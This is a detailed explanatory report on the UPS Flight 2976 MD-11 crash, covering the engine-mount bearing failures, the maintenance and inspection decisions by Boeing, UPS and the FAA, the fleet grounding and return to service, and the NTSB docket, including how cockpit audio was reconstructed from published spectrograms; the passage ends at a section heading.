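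A visual check therefore had little chance of finding anything until the race had split and its two halves had begun to slide out of the lugs. Mechanics had discovered the earlier failures in Boeing's 2011 letter by noticing pieces of the race sticking out. But Newsday (2026) reports that problems with these bearings are hard to spot unless mechanics remove the engine. Both can be true, because someone who shines a light between the lug and the clevis and knows that the race should be flush may well see that it is not, while someone looking over the whole mount for rust could easily miss the edge of a race that is slightly out of place.

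After the crash, inspectors found displaced races on three other MD-11s in UPS's fleet of 26. Some of those races may have moved after the airplanes' last visual checks, but three more cases make it unlikely that the whole problem was one careless inspection of N259UP.

The lubrication task is meant to service the joint, not inspect it. Mechanics grease the bearing much more often than they visually inspect it, and an alert mechanic might notice a displaced race. But a task card for greasing a bearing does not normally call for checking its position, and greasing does not reveal a crack on the inside of the race.

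### From Boeing's documents to a mechanic's task card

Boeing's maintenance planning document for the MD-11 lists the scheduled tasks and how often an airline should do each one. The aircraft maintenance manual explains how to do them. It also covers many unscheduled jobs, such as replacing a damaged part.

An airline uses the planning document to write its own maintenance program, which the FAA authorises. The airline's engineers then turn each task into a task card, the sheet of instructions that a mechanic follows and signs. A contractor working on a UPS airplane uses UPS's cards.

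The special detailed inspections of the lugs come under stricter rules because they are airworthiness limitations, which the FAA approves as part of the airplane's design and airlines must follow. UPS could not have postponed them beyond the limit on its own, and Boeing needed the FAA's approval to change the limit for every operator.

A recommendation in a service letter reaches a mechanic only if the manufacturer also changes the scheduled task or the airline's engineers decide to rewrite the card. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, the contractor that maintained UPS's MD-11s, told investigators that he or she had never heard of the 2011 letter "until now". The remark appears in interview transcripts that the NTSB released in May 2026. Boeing had sent the letter to operators, and because a contractor's mechanic would not normally see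 their correspondence, the mechanic needed a card that included the check.

### Why the check for a displaced race was not on the schedule

The mechanic simply checks that the race does not stick out beyond the forward or aft surface of the lugs. According to Flying Magazine's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing*, a Boeing service letter called for this check whenever mechanics inspected the aft bulkhead.

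In its submission to the NTSB, UPS said Boeing added the procedure to the maintenance manual but never to the federally approved schedule that would have made it a requirement (ABC News, *UPS never required inspection of part that failed*, 2026). Chris Hentz, a vice president of the contractor, told the agency that UPS required mechanics to check only for corrosion, not for signs of a failed bearing. The two statements are consistent, because if nothing in the schedule prompted UPS to add the check to its cards, the contractor's mechanics would have kept checking only for corrosion.

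Other evidence complicates UPS's account. According to the NTSB's January update, the 2011 letter stated that the general and detailed visual inspections of the aft mount would include the bearing. Both inspections were already scheduled. Aviation Week reports that Boeing revised their wording to mention races protruding from the lugs. If so, Boeing did not need to schedule a new inspection, because a mechanic following the current manual during an existing one would have reached this check.

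The disagreement is therefore about whether the manual's instructions for the scheduled inspections included the check. If they did, UPS's cards left out part of a job that the airline was already doing. If the check was a separate procedure, nothing in the schedule required it, and the omission was in Boeing's planning document. Comparing the manual, the planning document and the cards should settle this. The NTSB said in January that it was reviewing how the inspection had entered Boeing's documents and what UPS had done with it.

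UPS said in its hearing slides that it had incorporated revisions to the maintenance manual after the 2008 letter and decided in 2011 that it needed to do nothing more, according to Insurance Journal. Aviation Week's chronology suggests that the revised wording already existed by 2008. If UPS adopted that wording, then for 17 years its manual described how to recognise a broken race while its cards instructed mechanics to look for corrosion.

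UPS gave two reasons for not changing its program. First, Boeing had said that a failed bearing did not threaten flight safety and that the existing inspections in the planning document were sufficient. Second, UPS said it had received nothing from Boeing about bearing failures after 2011.

Greg Raiff, who owns several aviation maintenance companies, told Newsday that he would not expect an airline to go beyond the manufacturer's program in such a case, and that individual airlines should not be reinventing an airplane's inspections. Airlines ordinarily do follow the manufacturer's program, but they can inspect more often than it requires. FreightWaves reported that FedEx had done some inspection of its MD-11 pylons at each heavy maintenance visit since 2008, although Insurance Journal wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear what other operators had been doing differently. Boeing had sent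 FedEx the same letters as UPS, but FedEx had also found more broken races on its own airplanes.

### The October 2021 inspection

ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace completed the last two visual inspections of N259UP's left aft mount on October 28, 2021, just over four years before the crash.

The published record does not show that the mechanics overlooked anything. At its lifetime average of about 613 cycles a year, N259UP would have flown roughly 2,500 cycles between the October 2021 inspection and the crash. At the time of that inspection, the bearing race may have been sound, cracked on the inside, or already in two pieces. A visual inspection of the assembled joint could not have distinguished a sound race from one with internal cracks. If the race had already split and moved, a mechanic checking for corrosion might still have missed it.

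A finding of "no defects" in 2021 would therefore be weak evidence that the joint was undamaged, because it would mostly mean that the mechanics had not seen the kind of damage UPS had asked them to look for.

### Six weeks in San Antonio

N259UP was at the contractor's base for heavy maintenance from September 3 to October 18, 2025. Flying Magazine reports that investigators have examined the records of that visit to assess the quality of the work and the airplane's return to service. The mechanics lubricated the pylon bearings on the last day of the visit.

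The visual inspections of the aft mount were not due for another two years, and the special inspection of the lugs was due much later. So the airplane could spend more than six weeks in a hangar and leave with a failing engine mount even though no one had skipped a scheduled inspection of the mount.

At its lifetime average rate, N259UP would have made about 30 flights between leaving San Antonio and crashing. The amount of fatigue damage in the race and both lugs would be extraordinary for 30 flights, so some of it was almost certainly there while the airplane was in the hangar. The published evidence does not show how much of it a person could have seen.

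### Why some accounts give 60 months and others 72

The 60-month and 72-month inspection intervals are both correct, but they describe different programs. Boeing said in its 2011 letter that the visual inspections normally came every 60 months, so Rosenblatt (2026) described an inspection every five years in *Boeing warned 15 years ago about part problem*. UPS's program for N259UP required the inspections every 72 months.

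The NTSB's two reports do not explain the extra year. With the FAA's agreement, airlines can lengthen the interval between ordinary visual inspections if their records show that these rarely find anything wrong. Boeing may also have changed its recommendation after 2011. Either change would be normal for a part that everyone believed could fail without endangering the plane.

The longer interval did not cause N259UP to miss an inspection. The crash came 48 months after the October 2021 checks, so even on a 60-month schedule the next ones would not have been due until October 2026.

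The spacing of the two inspections mattered more. Boeing's 2007 assurance to the FAA had relied partly on staggering the general and detailed inspections, so that someone would inspect the mount every 30 months. On N259UP, the contractor finished both on the same day. If UPS had kept them together, nobody would have had to inspect the mount for up to 72 months, more than twice the gap Boeing had described.

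If the inspections had been staggered as Boeing assumed, the next one after October 2021 would have been due around April 2024, about a year and a half before the crash. It would have helped only if the bearing race had already moved and the mechanic knew to look for that. But Boeing had counted on those extra inspections when it judged the risk, and N259UP did not get them.

### Raising the limit for the lugs

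The MD-11's original limit for the special inspection of the lugs was 19,900 cycles. In 2014, according to Aviation Week, Boeing asked the FAA to extend the limits for 104 principal structural elements, including these lugs. It proposed 29,260 cycles, a 47 percent increase, and the FAA agreed.

Newsday and Teresa Konopka's *Guest Post* in AVweb both date the request to 2015. Boeing may have applied late in one year and received its answer early in the next. Konopka also says the request covered the spherical bearings, but the limit applied to the lugs, and the bearings had no special inspection for Boeing to postpone.

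Boeing wanted to let airlines do more of their major maintenance at the same time, which is an ordinary and legitimate aim. Much of the cost of inspecting deep structure comes from taking the airplane out of service and getting to the part, so airlines save a lot of money by doing several such jobs in one visit. Postponing a job for that reason is safe only if the part will last until the new date.

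To show that it would, Boeing submitted an analytical calculation of fatigue life from the airplane's certification. Such a calculation starts with the loads expected on a part during a typical flight and estimates how many flights will pass before a crack is likely to form. Engineers then apply a safety factor, because seemingly identical parts can have very different fatigue lives. The result depends heavily on the assumed loads, so a calculation for lugs that share their load evenly through an intact race would be of little use for estimating the life of lugs around a broken one.

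Manufacturers can also justify a longer limit with results from airplanes that have already had the inspection. There were probably few such results in 2014. An MD-11 as old as N259UP, flying at the same average rate, would have had only about 14,000 cycles by then. Unless other airplanes in the fleet had flown much more often, few would have reached 19,900 cycles and had the inspection that Boeing wanted to postpone.

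By 2014 Boeing had received service reports of damage to these lugs, and the published cycle counts were all well below the existing limit. The airplane with the cracked lug had flown 6,058 cycles. Boeing was asking to delay the first special inspection of that part until nearly five times as many cycles.

Justin Konopaske, Boeing's director of airframe service engineering, could not tell the hearing whether the engineers had considered those failures, because the company no longer had the relevant records. But he said Boeing should have shared what it knew with the FAA when it applied.

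### The FAA's review

According to Newsday, the FAA approved the request after a month without asking for more information. The package included 104 structural elements, an average of about five per working day. A single analysis may have covered many of them, so the average is only a rough guide to how closely anyone looked at the lugs.

An FAA witness told the hearing that the agency relies on the applicant for the data supporting such a request, AVweb reported. According to Aviation Week, the applicant's analysis considers both certification tests and experience in service, including cases from Boeing's safety reporting program. The evidence was therefore supposed to include reports from the fleet, and the FAA depended on Boeing to include them.

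NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy believed the FAA had reason to ask about the broken races. Even if the agency did not know about most of them, it knew that Boeing had sent operators a service letter about them, and Boeing had already reported two of the failures to it. She told the witnesses she was "confused" that the FAA had relied on data from the late 1980s instead of requesting more information or testing. AVweb also quoted her as saying that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures".

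Her criticism is well founded, but an FAA engineer who looked up the service letter and the 2007 case would have found no mention of a damaged lug in either, and would have had to ask what condition the lugs were in. Jeff Guzzetti, the former federal crash investigator, also thought the agency should have been more sceptical.

### First inspection or repeat inspection?

The figures of 19,900 and 29,260 cycles are better understood as thresholds, the age at which an airplane must have its first special inspection. Newsday and other outlets that carried the same Associated Press reporting describe the change as from "once every 19,900 cycles" to "once every 29,260", which makes both figures sound like repeat intervals.

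Aviation Week calls 29,260 the "initial threshold", and AVweb calls both numbers thresholds. A threshold is the point at which the first inspection is due. Structural inspections often begin late in an airplane's life and then recur at much shorter intervals. Engineers set the threshold by estimating when cracks might start to matter, and they base the repeat interval on how quickly a crack could grow from a size instruments can detect to a dangerous one.

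In its account of the hearing, Flying reported that mechanics originally had to inspect the lugs every 2,900 cycles and that the interval is now 450. The 2,900 figure may be the original repeat interval, which would be plausible beside a threshold of 19,900 cycles, but it is too doubtful to rely on because it also looks a lot like 29,200 with a digit missing.

In a smaller discrepancy, Aviation Week and the Associated Press give the limit as 29,260 cycles, while the NTSB's preliminary report gives 29,200. The higher figure is what Boeing proposed to the FAA, and the lower one is when the inspection was due under N259UP's own maintenance records. UPS may have rounded the limit down in its program, which an airline can do because inspecting early is always allowed. At N259UP's average rate, the difference is about five weeks of flying.

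News reports also differ on how many more takeoffs and landings the airplane had before the inspection was due. Insurance Journal's *UPS Plane That Crashed Had ‘Fatigue Cracks’ in Engine Mount* (2025) gives 8,000, while Carrier Management and Rosenblatt give about 7,000. The larger number is right for the lugs that broke, and the smaller one matches the separate inspection of the wing clevis, which stayed intact.

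Had N259UP kept flying at its average rate, it would have reached the 29,200-cycle limit in about 2039, when it was 47 or 48 years old. UPS would very likely have retired it before then. For an airplane flown like this one, the extension probably meant that the inspection of the lugs would never happen.

### Would the old limit have prevented the crash?

When it crashed, N259UP had flown 1,143 cycles past the old limit of 19,900. At its lifetime average, it would have passed that limit around the end of 2023, nearly two years before the crash. If it was flying more often by then, it would have passed the limit somewhat later. Either way, under the old limit UPS would have had to complete the special inspection before the accident flight, and would probably have done it during a heavy maintenance visit before the deadline.

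That is a strong reason to think the extension removed a chance to find the damage. The condition of the joint at the time is unknown, so it is unclear whether the inspection would have found the damage.

If the lugs had already cracked, instruments designed to find such cracks should have found them. Technicians preparing to test the lugs would very likely have noticed if the race had split and its halves had moved. But they might have passed a joint with cracks on the inner surface of the race and sound lugs, because the inspection concerned the lugs. To find those cracks, they would have had to remove the bearing and examine the inside of the race. Lugs can be sound even when the race has split, as the eddy-current test on one of the earlier MD-11s had shown.

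If N259UP had passed a special inspection, the next one might not have come before the crash. *Flying* gives a figure of 2,900 cycles. If that is the repeat interval, the next inspection would have been due at 22,800 cycles. The airplane crashed at 21,043 cycles.

The earlier failures are also a reason not to put too much weight on the extension. Homendy told the hearing that the cases documented from 2002 to 2009 had all occurred between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. The highest of these figures was still 6,250 cycles short of the original limit. If any of those airplanes had lost an engine soon afterwards, it would have happened even under the original schedule.

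Guzzetti made a similar point in November 2025, when he said that the part had failed long before its scheduled inspection. He was referring to the extended limit, but the earlier cases show that the original limit was also far too late for broken races. Nobody had chosen the original limit of 19,900 cycles with split races in mind, and it might have saved N259UP only because the aircraft's joint happened to hold together for longer than that.

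A first inspection would have had to come at less than a third of the original limit to catch the 6,058-cycle case. Rules adopted since the crash require mechanics to replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles. On that schedule, N259UP would have been on its sixth bearing by November 2025, and that bearing would have flown about 1,000 cycles.

The heavy maintenance visit in San Antonio in September and October 2025 may have been a better opportunity to find the damage than either cycle limit. If a split race caused the lugs to crack, as seems likely, it had probably split well before the airplane left the hangar, since cracks in two lugs are unlikely to start and grow to failure in about 30 flights. The halves may have been sticking out of the lugs by then. If every heavy maintenance visit had included a check for displaced races, a mechanic would have inspected the joint for them less than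 nine weeks before the crash. UPS could have added that check to its task cards at any time after 2011.

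## What happened to the other MD-11s after the crash?

All MD-11s stopped flying within days of the crash. Boeing advised airlines to ground them, and the FAA then banned flights for six months. UPS, which found displaced bearing races on three of its other MD-11s, never flew the type again. FedEx and Western Global Airlines, a small cargo carrier based in Florida, fitted new bearings and resumed flights in May 2026.

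### From Boeing's advice to an FAA order

On Friday, November 7, three days after the crash, Boeing recommended that MD-11 operators "suspend flight operations while additional engineering analysis is performed", Michigan Public (2025) reported. UPS grounded its MD-11s that day. They made up 9 percent of its fleet, according to AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes Pylon Lug Fatigue in UPS Flight 2976 Accident*. FedEx and Western Global also grounded their MD-11s. These groundings were still voluntary, because a manufacturer can only recommend them.

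The FAA made the grounding compulsory on November 8 with Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-23-51. Nobody may fly an airplane that does not comply with such a directive. The FAA usually invites comments on a proposed directive before adopting it, but *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the published text of the order, explains that the danger was too serious to wait. The FAA sent the emergency version directly to the owners it knew of, and the order bound each of them on receipt.

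The FAA acknowledged in the order that investigators had not yet found the cause. To issue the order, the agency only had to determine that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other airplanes of the same design.

Under the directive, an MD-11 could not fly until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs using a method that the FAA's continued operational safety branch had approved. The order did not specify a method, and the FAA did not approve Boeing's until May 2026, so an airline could not return its airplanes to service in November just by inspecting them.

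The FAA also barred ferry flights, in which a crew moves an empty airplane to a repair base, without its special approval. FedEx's 29 MD-11s stayed at the 16 airports where they had stopped, including Singapore, Tokyo, Honolulu and Anchorage. FreightWaves quoted a FedEx executive who thought a single ferry flight would be low-risk after an inspection but did not expect the FAA to allow one.

The FAA estimated that the order affected 109 airplanes on the US register. UPS and FedEx had about 55 between them, and Western Global had 19 aircraft in total, not all of them MD-11s. At least a third of the 109 must have belonged to other owners, and many of those were probably in storage.

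The ban hit Western Global hardest because MD-11s made up most of its fleet. In an internal memo, a vice president warned of "highly invasive" inspections, repairs and part replacements, and said the airline would furlough pilots from November 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on ‘Invasive’ Checks* (2025).

### Why the FAA included the DC-10

On November 14 the FAA replaced the order with Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-23-53, which kept the ban on the MD-11 and extended it to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a DC-10 with a modernised cockpit. The only reason the FAA gave was that the structure joining the engine to the wing was similar in design on all three. It did not say that a DC-10 had shown the same damage, but bearings in this position had cracked on DC-10s in the 1970s, so there was good reason to inspect the DC-10s too.

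The new directive covered 167 US-registered airplanes, 58 more than the old one. Few of those 58 were flying. The fleet database ch-aviation listed seven active DC-10s in the United States: four firefighting tankers at 10 Tanker Air Carrier, two refuelling tankers at Omega Air, and the flying eye hospital run by the charity Orbis. It listed eleven more in storage, ten of them FedEx MD-10s.

According to AVweb, NTSB staff said at the May hearing that inspectors later found a displaced race on one DC-10. That finding supports the FAA's decision to include the DC-10, although nobody has published the condition of that airplane's lugs.

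### Were the races on UPS's airplanes broken or only displaced?

Published accounts describe the three UPS airplanes differently:

- Aviation Week reported that UPS had found "fractured races".
- AVweb, citing NTSB staff, called the races "migrated", meaning that they had moved out of position.
- Lee (2026), in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*, wrote that the outer race had migrated out of its hole.
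- Rosenblatt wrote that the part had shifted, which indicated that it might have fractured or cracked, or be at risk of breaking.
- Flying Magazine mentioned cracks in other pylons, in a summary that gave no details.

The confirmed finding is that the races in the three new cases had migrated. According to AVweb, NTSB staff described the ten earlier cases as "fractured and migrated" but the three new ones only as migrated. The staff would probably have called the new races fractured too if they had known they were broken. Aviation Week may have relied on a docket document that the other outlets did not quote, but no published laboratory result confirms its account.

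The races had nevertheless very probably broken. The NTSB noted that in the earlier failures Boeing described to operators, the race had fractured around its whole circumference. Alternatively, an intact race may have worked loose and slid through both lugs. It would then stick out on one side and be recessed on the other, whereas a split race can stick out on both sides. The accounts do not specify which pattern the inspectors saw.

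All three airplanes had General Electric CF6 engines, as N259UP did. MD-11s also came with Pratt & Whitney engines, so the shared engine type could be a clue, but only if UPS had enough MD-11s with Pratt & Whitney engines that at least one would be expected on the list by chance.

### What the fleet inspections add

The inspections make it unlikely that the accident airplane's bearing was a rare exception, since about one in eight of the remaining UPS MD-11s had a displaced race. The proportion is about the same whether there were 26 UPS MD-11s besides N259UP, as Lee counts, or 26 including it, as other reports seem to count.

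That is a lot compared with the earlier record of ten known fractures among all operators in two decades. The airplanes were older by 2025, which may account for part of the increase. But the earlier count was almost certainly too low, because mechanics had not been looking for displaced races on UPS's airplanes.

NTSB member John DeLeeuw told the hearing that the three airplanes were "potentially in the same situation" as N259UP. All three had kept their engines, and the published accounts do not describe their lugs, so it is unclear whether any of them was close to losing an engine. The three airplanes do show that an airplane can fly with a displaced race long enough for a mechanic to find it.

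FedEx reported better results. Its executives told employees in May 2026 that inspectors had found no bearing or lug problems, and that some of the airplanes had flown 24,000 cycles, about 3,000 more than N259UP. By then, technicians had removed 16 of the 58 bearings in the fleet's wing pylons. One had begun to separate, which FedEx said it had caught before any cracks formed. A solid steel ring can hardly start to separate without cracking, so FedEx may have meant cracks in the lugs.

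FedEx's more frequent work on its pylons may explain the difference, but it could also be luck. If three bad airplanes were distributed at random among 26 at UPS and 29 at FedEx, all three would be at UPS about one time in ten. FedEx also had an interest in reassuring the employees who would fly and maintain the airplanes.

### The conditions for flying again

The FAA announced on May 11, 2026 that it had approved Boeing's protocol "for safely returning MD-11 airplanes to service", according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. It referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines, so most of the public detail comes from FedEx and from testimony at the hearing. An operator has to do three things:

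- Inspect the engine mounts closely and fit new bearings before an airplane flies again.
- Inspect each bearing every 450 cycles.
- Replace each bearing every 4,000 cycles.

The new bearing has no lubrication groove, and the outer edge of its ring is thicker. The repeat inspections combine eddy-current testing with ultrasonic testing, where a technician sends high-frequency sound into the metal and looks for echoes from a crack. FedEx's engineers developed new ultrasonic probes to detect fatigue on the inner surface of the ring, where the cracks on N259UP began.

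FedEx also practised fitting and removing the bearing 30 times to find a way to do it without damage. This was a sensible precaution because the part fails by fatigue, and a scratch made during installation can start a crack.

Boeing's engineers based their safety analysis on the original certification data, new modelling and FedEx's maintenance history, and concluded that the pylon assembly was safe as long as the bearing did not fracture. In 2007, however, Boeing had told the FAA that a bearing could fracture without making the joint fail.

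The May approval allowed operators to comply with the existing directive but did not cancel it. The FAA had called the directive an "interim action" and left open the possibility of further rules. At the hearing, an FAA witness said the agency was still reviewing the MD-11 and considering new bearings, inspections and life limits, according to AVweb. No final directive appears in public sources up to early December 2026. The May statement named only the MD-11, so it does not show when the DC-10s could return.

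### How much margin does 4,000 cycles give?

The earliest documented failure was on an airplane with 6,058 cycles. Replacing the bearing at 4,000 cycles removes it about two-thirds of the way to that point.

The real margin could be smaller, because that race lasted at most 6,058 cycles and others may have broken earlier without anyone recording it.

It could also be larger, because all the known failures started at a groove that the new bearing does not have. The redesign should make the ring last longer, but the earlier failures cannot show how much longer, and few of the new bearings can have flown 4,000 cycles yet.

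When engineers set a fixed life for a part, they commonly divide the life it reached in tests by three or more. Here, the shortest life on record, 6,058 cycles, is only about 1.5 times the replacement limit. The comparison is loose because 6,058 is a minimum, not an average, but I would not rely on the replacement limit alone.

The inspections every 450 cycles probably protect the airplane more. Each bearing should be inspected eight times before it reaches 4,000 cycles. The inspections will work if a crack takes much longer than 450 cycles to grow from a detectable size to a complete break, so that technicians have several chances to find it. Boeing presumably calculated this, but the published accounts don't include a growth rate for the new ring.

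The 4,000-cycle limit may hardly matter for many airplanes. At N259UP's average rate of flying, a bearing fitted in May 2026 would reach that limit in late 2032, and FedEx plans to retire its MD-11s by 2032.

### Why UPS retired its MD-11s and FedEx repaired them

UPS announced on January 27, 2026 that it had retired all its MD-11s, and it took a charge of $137 million. That is about $5 million per airplane, a modest loss for a large freighter and a sign that the old jets had little book value left. Boeing and the FAA had not yet settled on a repair, so UPS retired the jets without knowing whether they could have flown again.

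UPS had already said in 2023 that it would begin replacing its MD-11s with Boeing 767s, which burn less fuel. The crash, the three displaced bearing races and the prospect of a long grounding gave it reasons to finish sooner.

FedEx, by contrast, had decided in 2025 to postpone the MD-11's retirement from 2028 to 2032 because it wanted more room for international freight. Its MD-11s together carried 3 million pounds a day, and Justin Brownlee, a senior vice president, said a 767 could not fully replace one. Hiring other carriers, paying pilots overtime and repositioning aircraft cost FedEx $175 million in one quarter. This operating cost is not directly comparable to UPS's write-off, but it shows why FedEx was willing to pay for repairs.

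FedEx sent Boeing its maintenance records within a week of the accident, and some of its engineers then spent four months with Boeing in Seattle. Technicians removed the pylons wherever the airplanes were parked and shipped them to Memphis or Indianapolis for new bearings. On May 10, the day after a test flight, FedEx flew one MD-11 from Memphis to Los Angeles and another to Miami, according to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Western Global's first repaired airplane followed on May 23, Air Data News reported.

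FedEx had most of its MD-11s back in service by September 30. In early December it was using 24 of 28, with an average age of 33 years, according to the German news site aero.de's *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) puts the fleet at 29. FedEx has ordered eight 777Fs, due by 2029, and eight 777-8Fs, due between 2032 and 2034. Regulators have yet to certify the 777-8F.

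### The wider case against the MD-11

Some people wanted the grounding to be permanent. Louisville's congressman, Morgan McGarvey (2026), wrote to the FAA on April 24 that the MD-11 had suffered at least ten hull losses (accidents that destroy an airplane or damage it beyond economic repair) and had the highest hull-loss rate of any wide-body jet still flying in the United States. Part of his argument concerned instability on landing, which a new engine-mount bearing would not fix. FedEx uses training to address that problem. Anne Bechtold, its vice president of airline safety, told employees in May that the MD-11 had become the company's best-performing aircraft during landing.

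On November 25, 2026, a FedEx MD-11 arriving from Memphis ran off the end of a runway at Miami. Neither crew member was hurt. In *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami*, Ryan (2026) reported rain and a tailwind at the airport. The NTSB is investigating, and nothing published so far links the overrun to the engine mounts.

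## What did the NTSB publish in its docket, and why did it take the docket offline?

On the morning of May 19, 2026, as its hearing on Flight 2976 began, the NTSB published a docket of more than 2,000 pages. Two days later it took its whole docket system, which holds the files of thousands of investigations, offline because people had used images from one of the Flight 2976 files to produce an approximation of the cockpit recording. Federal law forbids the agency to release that recording. The docket for Flight 2976 was back online by May 30.

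### The contents of the docket

A week before the hearing, the NTSB had promised factual reports, photographs and other investigative materials. Funk gave the page count and mentioned new surveillance video of the engine coming off. CNN's Skores reported in *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* that the docket included a transcript of the cockpit recording and a PDF analysing its sounds.

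These materials serve different purposes, and some are much better evidence than others.

| Material | Purpose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factual reports | Record what specialists in one subject found or measured | Leave out why the accident happened |
| Maintenance and company records | Show what companies did and knew before the crash | Have gaps where a company kept no files |
| Interview transcripts | Preserve what pilots, mechanics and others remembered | Memory fades, and people already knew about the crash |
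| Company slides for the hearing | Set out a company's own account | Come from an interested party, after the crash |
| Photographs and video | Fix positions and the order of events | Cannot show a crack inside a joint |
| Cockpit transcript | Lists words and other sounds with their times | Depends on what listeners could make out |
| Sound spectrum study | Tries to identify sounds by their frequencies | May identify a sound without explaining it |

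The docket also held short biographies of the hearing witnesses, which Homendy said the NTSB had used to document their qualifications.

None of this material is a finding of cause. A laboratory report can establish that the bearing race cracked through fatigue. If the Board judges whether Boeing should have seen the earlier fractures as a warning, it will do so in the final report. The NTSB also does not endorse a document by putting it in the docket. Boeing's 2011 service letter is excellent evidence of what Boeing told airlines that year, but not that Boeing was right. UPS's hearing slides are weaker evidence of why the airline did not change its maintenance program in 2011, because UPS wrote them 15 years later, when victims were already suing it.

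### What was new

The 12-page preliminary report and the shorter January update had described the cracks in the lugs and the race, the 2011 letter about four earlier failures, and the outline of the flight data. In January the NTSB also said it was still reviewing how the check for a displaced race had entered Boeing's manuals and planning documents, what UPS had done with the 2011 letter, and what Boeing and the FAA had written to each other about it.

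The docket and the hearing supplied evidence on all three, and the number of known earlier fractures rose from four to ten. This changed the questions people asked about the crash. In January, the public record showed that the part had failed a few times and that Boeing had told its customers. By the end of May, it also included bent and cracked lugs that Boeing had left out of its letters.

The docket's smaller additions included video of the engine separation, which the preliminary report had shown only in still images. The docket also made the pilots' words public for the first time, along with interviews with pilots and mechanics.

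The NTSB's performance study of the failed climb was apparently missing, since no published account of the docket mentions it.

The NTSB continued to add to the docket after opening it. When the hearing closed, the agency said it would add the transcript and any exhibits admitted during the hearing, and it gave the parties and witnesses until June 19 to send in corrections. It expected the final report to cover much more than the hearing had.

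### Why investigators turn cockpit sound into pictures

A cockpit microphone picks up voices and the sounds of engines, alarms, switches and vibrating structure. Many of these sounds are hard to identify by ear, especially during a noisy takeoff, so specialists plot them.

In a typical spectrogram, time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, and the brightness or colour at each point shows how strong that frequency is at that moment. A steady tone makes a horizontal line. A thump makes a brief vertical smear because it contains many frequencies at once, and a machine speeding up makes an upward-sloping line.

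The position of a line can reveal how fast an engine is turning. A hypothetical fan with 40 blades, turning 50 times a second, would produce a tone of 2,000 hertz because blades would pass any fixed point 2,000 times a second. If the tone fell to 1,900 hertz, the fan would have slowed by 5 percent. A flight data recorder also stores engine speeds, but it samples them at intervals. Sound provides a separate check and can time a change more precisely. In principle, this method could help show whether Flight 2976's tail engine lost speed. News accounts of the study mention only the search for the source of the ringing.

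Alarms are easier to match because an electronic alarm normally has fixed frequencies and a fixed rhythm. In November 2025, according to the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, Inman pointed out that cockpit alarms have different meanings, and former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti thought the reported bell was probably a fire warning. Specialists can test this kind of guess by recording the alarm on another airplane and comparing the spectrograms of the two recordings.

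The NTSB seems to have done something similar. Skores reported that the docket's images included tests on another aircraft. The source of the ringing still remained unknown. Each failed match rules out a possible source, but the published accounts do not list the sounds the NTSB compared.

### Why the law allows a transcript but not the recording

Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB must generally provide a copy of any identifiable record it has received to anyone who asks, at reasonable cost. The exceptions include trade secrets, foreign investigations and, under subsection (c), cockpit recordings.

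That subsection bars the Board from publicly disclosing "any part" of the audio recording, or of a transcript of what the crew said to one another and to the ground. But it requires the Board to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. It makes no such exception for the audio and sets no end date for that ban.

The law also requires the NTSB to release the relevant parts of the transcript at the time of a public hearing, if it holds one, or otherwise once most of the other factual reports are in the docket. According to AeroInside, Inman described the second rule to reporters in November 2025, because the NTSB had not yet called a hearing. Once it called one, the transcript was due on May 19.

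The Board decides what is relevant, which matters because a cockpit recorder captures much more than an emergency, including the pilots' private conversation. The recorder from N259UP held 2 hours and 4 minutes of sound, according to the NTSB, and the takeoff and crash took up the last minute.

NPR traces the ban to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141. Before takeoff, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits, and about getting the joke on the recorder in case they crashed. They then failed to set the flaps and slats correctly, and the airplane crashed. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and according to NPR, Congress responded by passing the law.

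The dates do not quite fit. According to the historical notes in the U.S. Code, the subsection on cockpit recordings comes from an act of October 1982, six years before the Delta crash, and Congress restated it in November 1990. The crash may well have influenced the 1990 version.

Homendy gives three reasons for not releasing the audio: the privacy of the people on it, the integrity of investigations, and respect for victims and their families. A transcript gives the public the words and their timing while avoiding most of the harm to families, but readers cannot compare it with the recording. This problem is partly addressed by having specialists from the parties, whose interests often conflict, help the NTSB write the transcript.

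Other rules reinforce the ban. Each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other through a process called discovery, but the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* bars people suing over a crash, with some exceptions, from using it to get the parts of a transcript that the Board has not published. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) makes unauthorised release grounds for discipline. Staff listen to recordings in soundproofed rooms at the Washington headquarters.

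### How the images became sound

Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos about aerospace, noticed the spectrograms in the docket during the week of the hearing. He wrote on X that the NTSB might have accidentally released cockpit audio, and some of his followers took this as a challenge.

One of them, John McElhone, runs a small company that makes electrical turbines and knew nothing about audio. He told NPR that he used AI coding tools and had a result in about ten minutes. McElhone did not post his version online, but other people posted theirs. The clip that spread had background noise and echoes. It covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and the NTSB's tests on the other aircraft.

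A spectrogram can retain sound because any sound is a mixture of tones of different pitches and strengths, and the image shows how that mixture changes over time. Vowels differ mainly in which frequency bands are strong, and many consonants are short bursts with their own patterns. A detailed enough image therefore keeps most of what a listener needs to recognise words.

A spectrogram normally leaves out how the individual sound waves line up with one another, and an image can show only a limited number of steps in time, pitch and brightness. Software has to estimate the missing information, which probably accounts for some of the echoes and noise in the clips.

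AI let someone with no training recreate audio from a picture quickly, but the technique was not new. McElhone said that the AI was using existing tools, and that a person could have written the code by hand, though it would have taken much longer. An NTSB spokesperson told CNN that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture". That may be true of the people who prepared the docket, but it cannot be true of audio engineers in general, since the tools already existed.

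### Why the NTSB closed every docket

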